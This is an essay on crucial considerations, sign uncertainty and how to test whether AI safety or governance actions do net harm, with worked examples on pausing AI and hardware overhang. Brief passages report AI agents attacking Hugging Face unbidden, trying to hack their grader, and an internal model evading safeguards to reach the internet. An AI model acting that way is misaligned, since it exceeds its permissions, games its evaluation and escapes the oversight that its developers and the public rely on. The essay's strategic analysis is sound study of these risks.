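# Crucial considerations and sign uncertainty in AI safety and governance work

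## What a crucial consideration is

A crucial consideration is an argument or fact that would overturn a conclusion about where to direct effort. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in 2014 for people trying to improve the very long-term future. The idea matters for work on AI risk because much of that work depends on unsettled strategic questions, and an action meant to help can do harm if it relies on a wrong answer to one of them.

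Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposes a pause, meaning a halt to the development of more capable AI systems for a fixed time or until some condition is met. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that pausing would be "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, because AI's benefits are great, and because he believes that it can be safe if companies build it carefully. Eli Lifland replied a day later for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argued that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the US could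 manage without losing to China.

"Infeasible" means that no one could bring a pause about, while "undesirable" is a claim about the pause's sign. An action's sign is positive if its total expected effect is good and negative if that effect is bad, regardless of size. Amodei thinks a pause has a negative sign, and Lifland thinks it has a positive one. Someone who has read both and can't tell whether a pause does more good than harm has sign uncertainty about it.

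Amodei and Lifland both think the American lead over China is short. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei puts it at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The short lead strengthens his worry that a country which stops will be overtaken. Lifland draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks that getting the risk very low will take many years, and that a country less than a year ahead cannot take that long on its own, so it needs an agreement. In his view, a pause would give more time and show China that the US is serious. The two disagree about how long it takes to learn to build very capable AI safely, and about whether China would accept a deal. Neither has proved his case. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that things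 will go well if everyone does their job, and Lifland concedes in his own fallback plan that China might refuse.

Questions about enforcement also lead people to opposite verdicts. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause on frontier training, and the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state".

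### The companies, and why slowing down is on the table

Frontier AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build today's most capable AI models. A model gets its basic abilities in pretraining, which *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) describes as the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. Training compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, and increasing it has been one of the main ways to make models more capable. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend and, according to *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* (NDTV Profit), to keep them safe as their capabilities grow.

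Slowing AI development became a serious subject in the second half of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about it. AI systems had begun to do a growing share of the work of building their successors, which sped up progress. And a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, going after targets nobody had asked them to attack and trying to hack the program that graded their performance. In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluation work on capable models after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI said it lost ground to competitors because of this pause, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining of its next model until at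 least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Large Democratic gains in the midterm elections and growing public concern have also made legislation more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

Amodei wants what he calls pacing, which means controlling the speed of frontier development without necessarily stopping it. So he can oppose a pause and still delay his company's next model by six weeks.

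### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, introduced crucial considerations with the example of a hiker who has a map, a compass and a heavy load of water. The hiker is working out how much water to pour away so that he can travel faster without running out. Then he notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, so the needle may be pointing anywhere. His calculations about the water were sensible, but they no longer matter because he doesn't know whether he is walking towards his destination.

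The broad definition at the head of this section follows the first one in Bostrom (2014), *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*. Bostrom also gave a narrower definition for utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce. Under this definition, the standard of evaluation stays fixed, and a crucial consideration is one that radically changes the expected value of achieving a high-level subgoal chosen to serve it, such as "speed up nanotechnology" or "slow down AI". He kept the broader definition for cases where the standard itself is in doubt, since an argument against utilitarianism could also lead a utilitarian to change direction.

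A crucial consideration can radically change an action's expected value without changing its sign. Amodei thinks that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, so the extra time would have been wasted. He thinks that current models are very informative, and that an extra year or two could therefore greatly reduce the risk. On his view, slowing down went from nearly useless to very valuable, which is a crucial consideration for anyone deciding where to put their effort. But an action that was merely useless in 2023 did no great harm. Missing a reversal of sign is more dangerous, because the person's effort then makes things worse.

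### The nanotechnology ladder

Bostrom called a series of crucial considerations about one goal, each reversing the verdict of the one before, a deliberation ladder. His main example has seven rungs and concerns public funding for nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. Parts of it come from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*.

1. **Fund it.** Nanotechnology could bring large benefits in medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
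2. **Do not fund it.** Armies or terrorists could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction, which might threaten human survival.
3. **Fund it.** If the technology is possible, somebody will almost certainly develop it sooner or later. If responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will do the work and the danger will be greater.
4. **Do not add funding.** The responsible people are already ahead. More money only gets them there sooner, with less time to prepare for the dangers.
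5. **Push as hard as possible.** Almost nobody is preparing, and nobody will start in earnest until a massive project is under way. A project that begins early begins from a lower technical base and takes longer to finish, so starting now gives the longest time for preparation.
6. **Oppose extra funding.** The risk depends on more than preparation. If superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or ubiquitous surveillance arrived first, it might remove the danger from nanotechnology. Nanotechnology would not remove the danger from AI, which people will have to face anyway. It is therefore better for nanotechnology to come second.
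7. **Do not oppose it.** Opposition would antagonise nanotechnology researchers and look anti-scientific to others. A small group has little influence on national funding, and it would lose the goodwill it needs to get particular safeguards adopted.

None of these steps refutes the one before. The weapons in the second step, for example, are still possible at the seventh. The fourth and fifth steps both concern the time available for preparation and differ on one empirical question, when preparation begins. The last step is weaker than it looks, because it changes the question from what a government should fund to what a small group should say in public.

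Bostrom saw no clear reason to think that the seventh rung was the last, and his slides leave an eighth blank. This makes decisions difficult, because someone who happens to stop thinking after an odd-numbered rung will support nanotechnology or leave it alone, while someone who stops after an even-numbered rung will want less of it.

Still, he constructed the ladder as an illustration, and it treats every new point as decisive. A real estimate would weigh them. How much the third rung counts depends on how likely irresponsible developers are to step in, and how much the fourth counts depends on how far ahead the responsible ones are. For some values of those quantities, the second rung's conclusion would hold even after considering the later rungs. The example shows that one overlooked fact can reverse a reasonable conclusion, but not that conclusions never settle.

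Bostrom remarked that the same template could fit other technologies with benefits and dangers, and parts of it now appear in arguments about AI companies. Anthropic makes the third-rung argument in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its policy for managing catastrophic risk. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic adopted this reasoning in a rewrite of 24 February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*; earlier versions had committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Amodei makes a concession that parallels the fourth rung, saying that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better practices but that being ahead also speeds up the field.

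### Why reversals are common in this area

Someone who wants a healthy family, a decent career and some time off seldom finds an argument that reverses their whole plan, and then another that restores it. Bostrom offered four possible reasons why a person concerned with the very long-term future is more likely to encounter such arguments.

First, billions of people have pursued ordinary human goals and seen what happened, and evolution has more or less fitted human preferences to the opportunities around them. Nobody has that kind of feedback about the distant future. Second, the goal itself is hard to understand. For example, a utilitarian who thinks the universe might be infinite does not know how to add up the welfare in it. Third, humanity may be close enough to a turning point to make out some of what will shape the future, but still too far away to see what to do about it. Fourth, the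 conceptual tools for thinking about such questions are new, so people are still making basic discoveries with them.

A utilitarian also counts every future life at full weight, whereas most parents do not think raising a thousand children would be a thousand times better than raising one. For the utilitarian, an action's remote and unfamiliar effects can therefore outweigh all the familiar ones. The lack of feedback is a problem even without utilitarianism, because someone who only wants to avoid a catastrophe in the next twenty years also has no earlier arrival of superhuman AI to learn from.

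The same talk gives a small example of how far this can go. A secretary in Oxford's computer science department sets up a mailing list so that people no longer have to type in every address when they send an announcement. This takes almost no effort and saves everyone time. But the department may contribute to progress in AI, and for such a minor improvement, speeding up that progress could be the largest effect on the long-term future. Bostrom thought it better, on balance, for AI to arrive somewhat later. If he is right, the secretary has probably made the world very slightly worse in expectation.

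He offered this as a non-obvious question. The same list would also help anyone in the department who works on AI safety, and either effect is tiny, so the example is not useful as advice to secretaries. It is useful for showing where the sign comes from. Whether the mailing list does good depends on whether the department hastens AI and whether hastening AI is bad, not on anything about the list itself, such as how well it works or how much time it saves.

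### Tactical work and strategic questions

Most work on AI risk is tactical, such as drafting a bill, evaluating a model, or doing a research project. Its value depends on strategic questions about which direction things should move. Bostrom made much the same distinction between leverage, which is how much an intervention can achieve, and sign, which is whether more of something is desirable at all. He suggested setting leverage aside at first and working out the signs of a few large quantities to use as signposts.

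A good signpost has to meet two demands that are in tension. People must be able to tell whether an action raises or lowers the quantity, and they must have strong reason to believe that raising it is good. "Maximise expected value" fails the first demand because people can't tell from it what to do, even though more expected value is better by definition. "Maximise the number of people in this room" is easy to measure but fails the second, since nobody knows whether having more people in the room would be better. Bostrom gave tentative signs for about a dozen candidates between these extremes, including faster computer hardware and how far the leading AI project is ahead.

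Lifland's response to Amodei has good examples of tactical estimates. One of Amodei's legislative proposals is a 60-to-90-day waiting period before a company may use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. In the AI Futures Project's model, this rule delays the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, with a wide spread, on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. If these figures are roughly right, the waiting period is a much stronger measure than the pretraining delay.

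They do not settle whether the delay is worthwhile. Two months are valuable if alignment researchers can use them and harmful if they mainly let a less careful developer catch up. Similarly, an evaluation may detect a dangerous capability very accurately, but its effect depends on whether a company or government would hold the model back after a bad result, and whether a good result would speed up a release that the developer would otherwise have delayed out of caution. The value of research on what happens inside AI models also depends on whether the findings help developers make those models more capable.

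Doing the tactical work well does not prevent harm if the goal is mistaken. If slowing AI turns out to be harmful, a well-drafted bill that slows it does more damage than a poor one that companies can evade. A funder who asks only whether a team is competent and its plan realistic has not checked whether the plan would do good if it succeeded.

### What Bostrom suggested doing about it

Bostrom said that he had no crisp answer, and offered some things that one might try "a little bit of":

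- Avoid acting hastily, above all in ways that nobody can undo.
- Invest in more analysis, to find the crucial considerations that are still missing.
- Assume that a new argument changes expected values by less than it seems to at first, given how often such arguments turn up.
- Allow for uncertainty about morality itself, for instance by imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability.
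- Give more weight to near-term and convenient objectives while the long-term ones remain unstable.
- Build up civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely, and in particular its disposition to use its powers well, ahead of adding to those powers.

Two of these responses matter most to someone who must fund or do AI safety work now. The first is analysis through upstream strategy research, which is research that aims to settle, before anyone acts, the strategic questions that determine which practical actions are good. The second is to choose actions that do not depend on knowing the answers. These include cautious actions, which keep later choices open, and robust actions, whose expected effect stays positive across the plausible answers. Bostrom thought the last item on his list was close to robust, though he allowed that some further crucial consideration might show it to be a mistake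 too. Both responses assume that people can say something about the sign of an action. Those who believe in cluelessness would dispute this, because they think we have no justified belief about whether an action's total consequences are better or worse than those of the alternative.

Analysis also takes time, and it may be unclear whether waiting for the results does more good than harm. In September Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be able to take over the entire internet. On that timeline, a two-year study of whether to slow AI down would finish after its answer was most needed.

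## How to test whether an action could do net harm

Checking whether a particular action might backfire is worthwhile even when larger strategic questions remain open. It is also quicker than fully answering those questions, which can take years of research. The check has six steps. As an example, suppose a funder is deciding whether to pay an outside group to test new AI models for dangerous capabilities before companies release them.

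1. State the action and what would happen without it. The funder writes down the terms of the grant, then the likeliest course of events if she refuses. Perhaps the company tests its own models less thoroughly, and two of the group's engineers go to work for a government institute.
2. Name the variable that the action should change. Here it is the probability that a company releases a dangerous model. "Make AI go well" would be too vague, because nobody could tell whether the grant had moved it.
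3. Trace the effects on that variable and on others. The tests might catch a dangerous model. They might also make executives complacent, or show a rival company which capabilities are within reach.
4. List what could reverse the total. Most side effects are too small to do so. For each one that isn't, the funder writes out the chain of events from the grant to the harm, as carefully as the applicants wrote out the chain to the benefit.
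5. Estimate how probable each reversal is and how much harm it would do, in the same units as the benefit.
6. Check whether the reversal changes the decision. If it is improbable enough, the grant is still worth making. If it isn't, the funder can refuse, find out more first, or change the terms, for instance by requiring the group to keep sensitive results private.

### The baseline and the side effects

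Harm here means leaving the world worse than it would otherwise have been. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, uses the same definition and illustrates it with a first-year medical student who gives first aid to a badly injured pedestrian. A passer-by who was about to call an ambulance sees the student take charge and doesn't call. The pedestrian is better off than with no help but worse off than with the ambulance, so the student has done harm.

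A grant can do harm if the new project hires people away from a better one or discourages others from starting something similar. 80,000 Hours believes its announcement that it would research careers delayed similar attempts by others in its community.

If the baseline included the best alternative use of the funder's own money, every second-best grant would count as harmful. It is clearer to include what other people would have done in the baseline, and have the funder compare her own alternatives separately afterwards.

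Public health has some useful categories for the third step. *Development of an overarching framework for anticipating and assessing adverse and other unintended consequences* (Stratil, Biallas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes paradoxical effects, which run opposite to the intended direction, from externalities, which fall on unrelated outcomes. Scared Straight, a programme meant to reduce crime, had a paradoxical effect. Evaluations showed that it increased crime, as Dalton and Vollmer (2018) recall in a talk on avoiding accidental harm. Wells drilled in Bangladesh reduced deaths from diarrhoeal disease but had an externality, exposing an estimated 40 million people to harmful amounts of arsenic in the groundwater.

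Stratil and colleagues drew on 18 conceptual papers and 15 systematic reviews to make a checklist of eight areas where side effects may appear, including equality, the economy and the environment. They then checked it against the harms in four further reviews. This check tests whether the eight areas cover known harms, but it doesn't test whether using the list helps people foresee more of them. Still, a list makes people look beyond the outcome they had in mind. A version for AI might include competition between companies, the spread of dangerous knowledge, public trust and relations between states.

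### Outcome robustness and implementation robustness

An action can backfire because its goal is mistaken, or because it doesn't serve the goal. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (2025) separates these problems, using a framework he credits to Anni Leskelä. An action has outcome robustness if moving the target variable in the chosen direction would be good on balance. It has implementation robustness if it moves that variable as intended without changing other variables in ways that might outweigh the gain. In both cases, the argument for the action should not depend heavily on things that are unusually hard to estimate, above all crucial considerations that nobody has discovered yet.

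DiGiovanni's example of failed outcome robustness concerns the far future. Much AI safety work aims to stop AI systems with the wrong goals from taking control. DiGiovanni thinks it is unclear whether space colonisation by humans would be better than colonisation by such systems, because each could turn out in many different ways. If he is right, it would be uncertain whether even an action that reliably prevented an AI takeover did more good than harm. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has much less reason to share this doubt.

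A less exotic example is lengthening the top AI project's lead over its nearest rival. Bostrom's best guess was that this lead should be long, ideally many years, so that the leader could slow down near the end of development and add safety measures. But even an action that reliably lengthened the lead would do harm if the leader used the time to entrench its own power instead.

Implementation robustness fails if safety work makes AI companies complacent and so raises the risk of humans losing control to AI. It also fails if the work lowers that risk but makes extinction from another cause more likely, such as a war between great powers with new weapons of mass destruction. DiGiovanni presents these as possibilities and does not quantify them. In public health terms, complacency would be a paradoxical effect and the war an externality. Outcome robustness is less of a problem in public health,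 because fewer deaths from diarrhoea are good on almost any view.

DiGiovanni warns that people can easily check one kind of robustness and wrongly conclude that an action is robust overall. For example, nearly everyone agrees that fewer AI accidents would be good, but this doesn't show that a programme for preventing accidents would be good too. The funder of the testing group can be fairly confident that fewer releases of dangerous models would be an improvement, so she should spend her time on the more doubtful question of whether testing leads to fewer such releases.

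### The break-even probability

The fifth step needs some arithmetic. Suppose that an action produces a benefit B if things go well and a harm H if they go badly, both measured against the baseline, and that the probability of the bad case is p. Its expected value is

(1 − p) × B − p × H.

The expected value is zero when p = B/(B + H), the break-even probability. If the bad case is more probable than that, the action is net harmful in expectation.

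If B = 3 and H = 6, the break-even probability is 3/(3 + 6), or one third. If the funder thinks the bad case has a probability of 0.25, the expected value is 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 6 = 0.75, and the action is worth taking if nothing better is available. At a probability of 0.4, the expected value would be −0.6. The break-even probability falls as the harm grows relative to the benefit. If the harm is nine times the benefit, any probability above 10% gives the action a negative expected value.

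Medicine has a similar formula for deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have a disease, but it uses the probability of the good case, in which the patient is ill and the treatment helps. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the treatment's benefit and H is its harm. A treatment whose benefit is nine times its harm is therefore justified once the probability of disease exceeds 10%. The study presented hypothetical cases of lung clots and leukaemia to 41 people, nearly all practising physicians. Fewer of them chose to treat as the benefit shrank relative to the harm, as the formula predicts. But a model that also included regret and intuition fitted their choices better than the formula alone, even though the instructions had included the threshold. This small study suggests that people respond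 to the stakes in roughly the right direction without calculating the threshold, which is a reason to write the numbers down.

A funder will rarely know p precisely, but often she doesn't have to. If well-informed people's estimates range from 0.05 to 0.25, they still agree on the sign, because the whole range lies below the break-even probability of one third. If their estimates range from 0.2 to 0.5, she has sign uncertainty. The size of the harm may be just as uncertain. If B is still 3 but H could be anywhere from 3 to 12, the break-even probability could be anywhere from one half to one fifth, so a p of 0.25 no longer settles the sign.

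The formula has only two outcomes, so it can hide a rare disaster. If the total probability of a bad case stays at 0.25 but splits into a 0.20 chance of losing 6 and a 0.05 chance of losing 30, the expected value falls from 0.75 to −0.45. An estimate of H should therefore average the harm over all the bad cases, including the worst, weighted by their probabilities, rather than use the first bad case that comes to mind.

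The formula also treats the probabilities and the stakes as unrelated. *The threshold model revisited* includes a version of the medical model in which the two depend on each other, and the same can happen with AI. When companies are racing hard, a testing programme may be more likely to backfire and may also do more damage if it does. An estimate of H made when competition was weaker would then be too low.

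### Harmful, or only less useful

An objection to an action, if correct, may show that the action does harm or only that it does less good than its supporters believe. People often confuse these two claims, and *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a 2023 essay, criticizes the debate over pausing AI for doing so. One argument against a pause is that it would create a hardware overhang, computing power that accumulates while training is restricted and could then produce a sudden rise in capabilities. Some critics mean that the overhang would make a pause worse than no pause, while others mean that it would make a pause less helpful than a naive estimate suggests. The essay distinguishes both claims from the objections that campaigning for a pause would be bad publicity and that the effort would do more good elsewhere.

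People should act differently depending on which of these claims they believe. Only those who think a pause would do net harm have reason to oppose one that a government is about to introduce. Those who think it would help less than people expect should still welcome it, and those who think campaigning is a poor use of effort should welcome it and work on something else.

The wording of an objection doesn't always show whether it makes an action less useful or makes it harmful. In the example with B = 3, H = 6 and p = 0.25, an argument that lowers the benefit to 2.5 leaves an expected value of 0.375, so the action is less useful but still good. Lowering the benefit to 2 brings the expected value to zero, and anything lower makes the action harmful. Without the bad case, the expected value would stay positive as long as any benefit remained. So when an action already carries some risk of harm,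 an objection that is only about usefulness can reverse the sign, and the only way to know is to recalculate the expected value.

### Whether an indirect effect needs a special argument

An action's first-order effect is what it does directly, and its second-order effects come from what follows, such as other people's reactions. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that second-order effects sometimes outweigh first-order ones, but that "your prior should be against" this until someone has examined the details. On this view, a critic who thinks that a pause would backfire needs to give a specific argument, not just point out that an overhang is possible.

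An indirect harm usually requires several things to happen in turn. If a backfire has three steps and each has a 60% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a probability of about 22%, though every step sounds likely. It is also easy to leave a step out. *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives an example. The economist Robin Hanson listed ten propositions that together supported signing up for cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, and gave each a probability of 50 to 80%. If the true probability of even one were 1 in 100,000, or if he had overlooked an eleventh condition that was very unlikely, his calculation would be badly wrong.

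But direct benefits can also depend on a long chain of events. The testing grant prevents a catastrophe only if the group finds the danger, the company believes the result, and somebody then holds the model back.

Dalton and Vollmer point out that people choose projects because the effects they can see are positive. Nearly every proposal that reaches a funder therefore has a good first-order effect, and she can infer little from it about the effects nobody has looked for.

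Dalton and Vollmer give two reasons why the hidden effects might even lean negative. The first is what Bostrom calls the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten people each estimate the value of a project that any one of them could carry out alone, and the project is in fact harmful. Even if their estimates are right on average, some will be too high, and the most optimistic person will go ahead. A majority vote before anyone acts would reduce the problem. The curse matters much more for publishing a dangerous finding, which one researcher can do, than for an international pause, which needs many governments to agree.

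Dalton and Vollmer's other reason is that a random disturbance to something going unusually well will more often make it worse. They had the effective altruism movement of 2018 in mind. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks AI safety is going badly should expect a random disturbance to be more likely to help. Dalton and Vollmer also describe good indirect effects, such as the skills people gain from running a project and the information others can use afterwards. Their general reasons are too weak to determine whether a particular action would do net good or net harm.

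The presumption that an action's direct effect outweighs its indirect effects should be stronger when the direct effect is closer to what people ultimately care about. Bostrom's mailing list directly saves a few people some typing and affects the arrival of AI only indirectly. For someone who cares about the long-term future, that indirect effect could easily be larger, and taking it seriously requires no special argument. A pause directly delays dangerous systems, which is close to what its supporters ultimately care about, so a critic has more to outweigh. If the critic describes a mechanism for an indirect effect and estimates its rough probability and size, that estimate should replace the presumption, and the effect can't be dismissed just for being second-order.

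A supporter of an action also can't dismiss the effects nobody has thought of by assuming that they cancel out. *What to do about near-term cluelessness in animal welfare* calls this assumption too strong for efforts to help animals.

### How far to move for a new argument

Bostrom advises changing course by less than a striking new argument seems to warrant. This makes sense because someone who has just discovered one crucial consideration should expect that they have missed others, some of which may favor the opposite course.

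Suppose that the funder had put the chance of her grant backfiring at 0.15. With B = 3 and H = 6, its expected value was 1.65. She then reads a clever argument about complacency. If she accepted it fully, she would raise the probability to 0.5, and the expected value would fall to −1.5. If she raises her estimate only halfway, to 0.325, the expected value is 0.075. The new argument then doesn't reverse her decision, but the grant is barely worth making, and she has good reason to look for a safer version of it.

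Nobody has a formula for the right discount, and half is only an illustration. GiveWell proposed a stricter approach, limiting how much any uncertain line of reasoning can affect a decision, however large the effect it points to. A shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another would then get no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising. The argument would get more weight only if its supporters made it less uncertain, and the lack of a known flaw wouldn't be enough. GiveWell describes the certainty needed as the odds that a conclusion would stay the same if people had more information, perspectives and intelligence.

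This rule would also have held back some sound arguments. GiveWell partly accepts this drawback. It thinks long explicit chains of reasoning are better for discovering important new ideas, and the cautious method is better for choosing what to do. The cautious method also gives weight to conventional wisdom and past experience, which help less with a technology that has few precedents.

The discount applies to speculative arguments, not to facts that someone can check. Bostrom's hiker has seen that the magnet in his compass is loose, so he would be foolish to keep half-trusting the needle. Likewise, if the funder learns that the company has already refused to give the testers access to its models, she should give that fact full weight. The discount should also apply to arguments on both sides. The case for funding the group was once a new argument too, and if nobody has tested it since, it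 deserves no more trust than the objection.

### Common errors

One common mistake in following these steps is to count the indirect effects on only one side. A critic of the testing grant might mention complacency but forget that the grant would train people to test models, and a supporter might make the opposite mistake. A list of indirect effects that all point the same way is a sign of this error. Checklists of harms can also cause it. 80,000 Hours describes six ways of doing accidental harm, and worries in the same guide about discouraging people from starting valuable projects.

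An unrealistic baseline is harder to notice because it often goes unstated. Opponents of a flawed AI bill may compare it with a better one that no legislature is about to pass. Its supporters may compare it with a world without any safeguards, although companies already have some of their own. You can find the error by asking who would bring about the alternative, when, and why they haven't already. If nobody can answer, the alternative is not going to happen.

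When any one of several objections would be enough to make an action harmful, the chance of harm depends on how correlated the objections are. Suppose that the funder hears three such objections to her grant and gives each a probability of 0.2. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49, well above the break-even probability of one third. But if all three rest on the assumption that companies treat a passed test as permission to hurry, and are right or wrong together, the chance is only 0.2, and the expected value is 1.2 instead of about −1.4. She can check for a shared premise by supposing that one premise is false and counting how many objections still hold. She should also ask whether the critics reached their views separately or all read the same essay. Sometimes each objection would add its own harm, and then correlation leaves the expected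 loss unchanged but concentrates it in a single, much worse case.

The last error is to stop searching once the preferred answer appears. Besides the nanotechnology ladder, Bostrom had a comic one about whether to vote in a national election. Whenever his voter finds an argument against voting, the voter goes back to watching football on television, then thinks of another argument for voting. Bostrom admitted that the list ended where it did only because "we ran out of steam". A voter who would rather watch football could always stop at an argument against voting. So it is suspicious when the final consideration on someone's list supports what they wanted at the start and the verdict would flip without it. Deciding beforehand how long to search makes it harder to stop at a convenient point, and so does asking someone who hopes for the opposite answer to add to the list.

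## Judging a pause on AI development: the hardware overhang objection

A pause is supposed to give safety researchers and governments time to catch up with AI. According to the hardware overhang objection, it may only store up progress and release it all at once. Suppose governments ban training runs above today's size for three years. During the ban, chip makers keep releasing better chips, and researchers keep finding methods that get more out of each one. When the ban ends, developers can use three years of improvements immediately, and within months they reach a level they would otherwise have approached in several steps. Without the ban, people would have had time to find and fix the problems with each generation of models before the next one arrived.

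Many critics who raise this objection fear sudden progress as much as pause campaigners do, but they think a pause would make it more likely.

### An early version of the objection

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause would make catastrophe more likely, partly because AI capabilities would jump when it ended. Most proposals at the time would have restricted AI software but not chips, which are politically harder to restrict because they have so many other uses. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power per dollar of the graphics chips that developers use to train AI doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. Belrose acknowledged that ending a pause gradually would make the jump smaller, but she expected governments to end it hastily or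 haphazardly.

She also thought that a pause would push AI research underground and into countries with looser rules, and that it would harm alignment research. Alignment researchers make progress by testing ideas on models and correcting what goes wrong. Under a pause they could only use models no stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. As evidence that a pause would harm alignment research, she pointed to the years before 2020, when nobody had a general-purpose model to study. She thought researchers spent those years on theory and toy experiments that achieved very little and spread some misleading ideas.

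The claim about alignment research is weaker now than when it was made. It depends on how much researchers can learn from the models available at the start of a pause, and they can learn far more from the models of late 2026 than from GPT-4. Some of these models have attacked a company without being asked to, so researchers have plenty of misbehaviour to study. Amodei thought in 2023 that slowing down would be nearly useless, but he later changed his mind for roughly this reason. Belrose's historical comparison was also weak, because it relied on researchers who had no capable models, while researchers during a pause would have good models and just couldn't get better ones.

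### How large the overhang could be

The overhang can be written as a product of three kinds of growth:

hˣ × aʸ × sᶻ

Here h is the yearly growth in the computing power that a dollar buys, a is the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency (how much more a developer gets from the same computing power), and s is the yearly growth in spending on the largest training run. The exponents x, y and z are the number of years each kind of growth continues during the pause. The result is the multiple by which a developer could increase the effective computing power of a training run on the day the pause ends.

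In the online discussion of the 2023 essay against the argument from overhang risk, one commenter used this reasoning to reach a factor of about 32,000 for a three-year pause. The commenter noted that one Nvidia graphics card was four times as good at running AI models as its predecessor, and assumed three more such generations in three years, for a factor of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Algorithms had historically improved faster than hardware, so the commenter included another factor of 64 for them. Spending that doubled every year would contribute a factor of 8, for a total of 64 × 64 × 8 = 32,768.

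The hardware figure is much too high. Nvidia released those two cards about two years apart, so three generations would take around six years. At Belrose's doubling time of two and a half years, hardware improves by a factor of only 2.3 in three years.

The figure for algorithms is closer to current estimates. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year, or 43 times in three years. It bases this estimate on a theoretical model and on how the length of the tasks that models can complete varies with training compute within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. If spending still doubles every year, the overhang is 2.3 × 43 × 8, or about 790, which is about a fortieth of the commenter's figure but still very large.

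All this assumes that nothing slows down during the pause. If instead chips improve as before (a factor of 2.3), algorithmic progress runs at half speed (6.5), and spending grows for one year before investors lose interest (2), the overhang is the product of the three, or about 30. If only the chips improve, it is 2.3.

| Three-year pause | Hardware | Algorithms | Spending | Overhang | Equivalent in ordinary progress |
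|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The commenter's figures | 64 | 64 | 8 | about 32,800 | 3 years |
| Current estimates, nothing slows | 2.3 | 43 | 8 | about 790 | 3 years |
| Algorithms at half speed, spending grows for one year | 2.3 | 6.5 | 2 | about 30 | 18 months |
| Only hardware improves | 2.3 | 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 4 to 5 months |

The last column is the most useful for judging a pause. With these estimates, effective computing power grows about ninefold in an ordinary year, so three years without a pause would have produced a factor of 790 anyway. In the third row, developers who used the whole backlog on the first day would still be 18 months behind where they would have been without a pause, which is half of the delay.

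The table also shows that "hardware overhang" is a misleading name. In the second row, better chips account for a factor of 2.3, and better methods and bigger budgets for a factor of more than 300. The backlog would therefore be small if a pause stopped research and investment but let chip makers continue, and could be huge if it stopped only the largest training runs.

None of these figures is precise. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over three years, that interval alone would put the overhang in the second row between about 110 and 2,700.

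### Whether the backlog would build up and how fast developers could use it

The 2023 essay replied that a pause reduces demand for every input to AI progress. If developers can't train larger models, chip makers have less reason to invest in better chips and new factories, investors put less money into research, and fewer people enter the field. According to the essay, a sharp jump is likely only if a pause holds back one input while all the others grow at their usual speed.

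The commenter answered that chips have other buyers. Nvidia became a large company by selling cards for video games, and demand for running existing AI models would keep growing during a pause. Another commenter expected chip makers' investment to fall only after a few years, because they commit to new designs years in advance. This commenter also thought that people would stay away from the field only if they expected a pause of five years or more. These are good points about short pauses, and the growing commercial use of AI has strengthened the one about running models. But they apply much better to hardware than to the other inputs, because spending on video games funds better chips without improving training methods or raising the budget for the next frontier model.

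The essay's other reply was that a backlog takes time to use. Developers have to build data centres, learn how to train at the new scale and fix what breaks, and some of these steps can't start until earlier ones are finished. Many people who worry about an overhang believe that most useful alignment work will happen in a short final period, perhaps a couple of years, with models close to the dangerous level. If so, the overhang shortens that period only if developers use up the backlog in less time than the period would otherwise last. A backlog that took two years to use would not shorten a two-year final period.

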